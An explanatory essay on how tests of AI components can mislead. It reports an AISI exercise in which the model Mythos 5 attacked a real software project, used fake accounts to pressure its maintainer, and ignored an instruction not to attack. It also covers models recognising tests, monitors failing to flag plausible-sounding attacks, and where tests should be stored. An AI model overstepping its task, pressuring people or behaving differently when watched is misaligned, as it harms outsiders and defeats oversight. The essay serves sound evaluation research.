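A test can be secret and intact but still mislead if the component behaves differently during it. Even an image sorter can do this. If all the stored test pictures came from the old camera, the sorter may learn to handle pictures from the old and new cameras differently, and keep its earlier skill only on those from the old one. A language model can also infer that someone is probably testing it.

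An incident in July 2026 shows how this complicates a comparison between versions. AISI gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 an exercise in breaking into a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, according to AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it. AISI says that this did no real-world harm.

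During the attack, Mythos 5 described the maintainer as part of the simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the incident in a simulator with no internet connection to see how much this mistaken belief mattered. The researchers took the model's summary of its work from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. Even with all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run. When they added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

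They also asked the model directly about the situation. With about four pieces of information in place, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. The model would therefore have passed a stored test question about whether to attack, just as the farm's 200 unchanged moral verdicts gave a pass.

Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model, did not attack in the replay. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often reasoned that someone might be testing its alignment. They then ran eight models through 100 other simulated scenarios and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, and three newer Claude models did so in 1% or fewer. But the newer models were also much more likely to raise the possibility of an alignment test, which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of runs.

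The lower rate could mean that the newer models behave better, or that they are better at spotting tests. Suppose, for illustration, that a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test. Two very different successors to Mythos 5 would then get the same score:

| | Misbehaves when it doesn't recognise a test | Recognises the test | Measured misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 61% | 2% | 60% |
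| New version that behaves better | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| New version that spots tests better | 61% | 98% | 1% |

The truth may lie between these extremes. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment.

A low score can also mean that a model didn't manage to misbehave. GPT-5.5 never delivered malicious code, but it mainly cited practical obstacles rather than the harm. The rate was 7% for its successor GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. That looks like a serious regression, but GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret because it stated in 89% of runs that the simulator was inventing the responses to its actions, and it may behave differently when it believes its actions have real effects. However, Mythos 5 had also called its target simulated, wrongly. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to treat misconduct as important evidence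 even when the model says nothing is real.

### Does recognising a test change much?

One way to tell the two readings apart is to compare runs in which a model suspected a test with runs in which it didn't. *SayDo* (2026), a safety test for models that control robots, made this comparison on hazardous tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of the others. Two other models with public weights also acted unsafely less often when they suspected a test. But suspicion didn't reliably determine what a model did. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was in a simulated test and that refusing might be right, then poured the liquid anyway.

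The comparison has two weaknesses. The episodes that look most like tests may also have the most obvious hazards, so the model might have refused those anyway. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Deckenbach and others suggesting that what models learn about tests in training may make them act more safely even when their reasoning never mentions a test.

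Experiments that change a model's suspicion that it is being tested give mixed results. The same paper cites Schoen and colleagues, who found that inserting or removing thoughts about being tested in a model's reasoning changed its rate of covert misconduct. Knecht and colleagues tried something similar on reasoning models with public weights and found small effects at most. The size of the problem seems to vary between models, so the farm can't correct its scores by a standard amount.

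Access to a model's internals may help. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Hua and colleagues trained a model to act differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its internal signals so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. An outside tester would need the developer's permission to do that.

It is sometimes best for an evaluator to give no verdict. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model's responses so often included statements that it was being tested. In an admission gate, that result would count as a deferral.

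### Tests held by the client

A company that builds a language model into its product often has to maintain its own tests. The model runs on the provider's computers, and the provider can change it without changing its name or telling anyone. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) collects examples of such silent changes. Chen and colleagues found that the share of GPT-4's code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. In 2025, Anthropic reported three faults in the systems that served its models, one of which had misrouted up to 16% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4.

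Chishti and colleagues propose that the client write down what the model must do for its product, group the tests by the kind of harm a failure would cause, and set a separate threshold for each group. For an assistant that writes code, they suggest that more than 95% of its database programs should pass their tests, all of its structured data should have the right format, and none of its code should contain a security violation. If a group doesn't meet its threshold, the client reviews the change before relying on it.

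Chishti and colleagues tried this by hand with 25 requests and seven Claude models, repeating each request three to five times. One piece of database code from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a security-related test the next, while the newer Sonnet 4.5 gave stable results on both days. They suspect a silent change, but chance could also explain the result. A model that fails a test in one run out of five will pass three runs in a row about half the time. They acknowledge that they chose their limits by intuition and don't yet know how many repeats are enough.

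Calling these tests a "gate" also overstates what a client can do. If the provider has already replaced the model, the client can't keep using the old one or run it again for comparison. But it can save the old model's answers to every test beforehand and keep another supplier's model ready as a fallback. It should also spread its tests over the week, because a check on Monday won't reveal a fault that begins on Tuesday.

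*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* deals with products such as software for running clinical trials. It points out that a language-model feature's behaviour can shift because of a new model, new instructions, or a change to the program that finds relevant documents or to the documents themselves, even if the product's visible code stays the same. Because the framework's test suite is frozen, the maker can change one of these parts at a time and see which one caused a failure. If behaviour shifts far enough, the maker may have to notify a regulator.

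The maker of such a product is also the only party that knows what the product shouldn't do. A provider might be pleased that its model gives sound advice on treating patients. The same advice, even if correct, could break the rules in an assistant meant only to explain how the trial software works, but no general test from the provider would count it as a failure.

The product's maker can also leak tests, because each time it runs its suite on a hosted model, it sends the provider a copy of every question. The maker should keep the expected answers private, save some questions for major updates, and check whether its contract lets the provider train on what it receives.

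### Tests held by an outside body

An outside body is better placed to look for harm that neither the provider nor its clients would notice or want to find. It can also test several companies' models on the same scenarios, as AISI did. Without that comparison, Anthropic's customers could not have known whether Mythos 5's behaviour was unique to that model.

Independent checkers take longer and have less information. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training had rewarded Mythos 5 for finishing tasks and so encouraged it to reason its way to convenient conclusions, but they lacked the details of the training needed to confirm this. To study the incident at all, AISI and Anthropic had to agree on which researchers could read the full records. Their two analyses came out on the same day in October, nearly three months after the incident. That delay would be far too long for a robot that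 needs to know the same night whether it can still recognise dogs.

An outside tester can also make mistakes. AISI's test gave Mythos 5 a route to real people, and AISI has since tightened its security. AISI has also built a tool that imitates the everyday work of a coding agent inside an AI company, to make its alignment tests harder to detect. Realistic tests of dangerous behaviour need especially strong barriers, because a model that does not detect the test may try to do real damage.

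The outsider can't rely on the component's own explanations either. Järviniemi and colleagues note that in a separate incident at Anthropic, the company's monitor would probably not have flagged what Mythos 5 did, because the model's reasoning made the attack sound acceptable. A monitor needs access to the model's actions as well as its reasoning.

### What to store where

Leakage, tampering and recognition mostly turn failures into passes. Suppose an intact test fails 90% of harmful updates and 5% of sound ones. In a fifth of cases, something has compromised the test, and every version passes. The results then look like this:

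| | Harmful updates | Sound updates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail an intact test | 90% | 5% | 18 to 1 |
| Fail when a fifth of tests are compromised | 72% | 4% | 18 to 1 |
| Pass an intact test | 10% | 95% | 1 to 9.5 |
| Pass when a fifth of tests are compromised | 28% | 96% | 1 to 3.4 |

When a component holds its own tests, a pass is much weaker evidence of safety, though a failure is still as strong a sign of harm. Tests that can approve an update should therefore be kept elsewhere, but the component can safely hold tests that can stop one.

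| Test | Where to keep it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chip test | In the component | Learning the test input doesn't mend a broken circuit |
| Fifty practice pictures | In the component | They quickly expose severe forgetting, and nobody uses them to approve an update |
| Checksums of the approved files | With the client | If the component held them, a fault could change the file and its checksum together |
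| The 400 pictures, their labels and the scoring code | With the client | The sorter has to see each picture but never needs its label |
| New pictures for major updates | With an outside body | Nobody can train on them beforehand |
| Tests of harmful conduct | With an outside body, among ordinary requests | The assistant is less likely to recognise them, and the farm can't train it to pass them |

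On the farm robot, the client and the component may share a computer. Moving the test pictures from the sorter's folder to the planner's achieves little if the training program can write to both. The planner's copy should be in memory that the training program can't open, and the software that receives the pictures for a test should delete them after each run. The planner can then return a single verdict and keep the list of failed pictures for the engineer.

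A small farm probably has no institute to call on, but it could swap tests with a neighbour. Each farm would photograph its own animals, label the pictures, and run the other's sorter on them, making sure the other farm had never seen them. The neighbour's yard may have different light and breeds, so each farm should send its old sorter along with the new one, as with any new test set.
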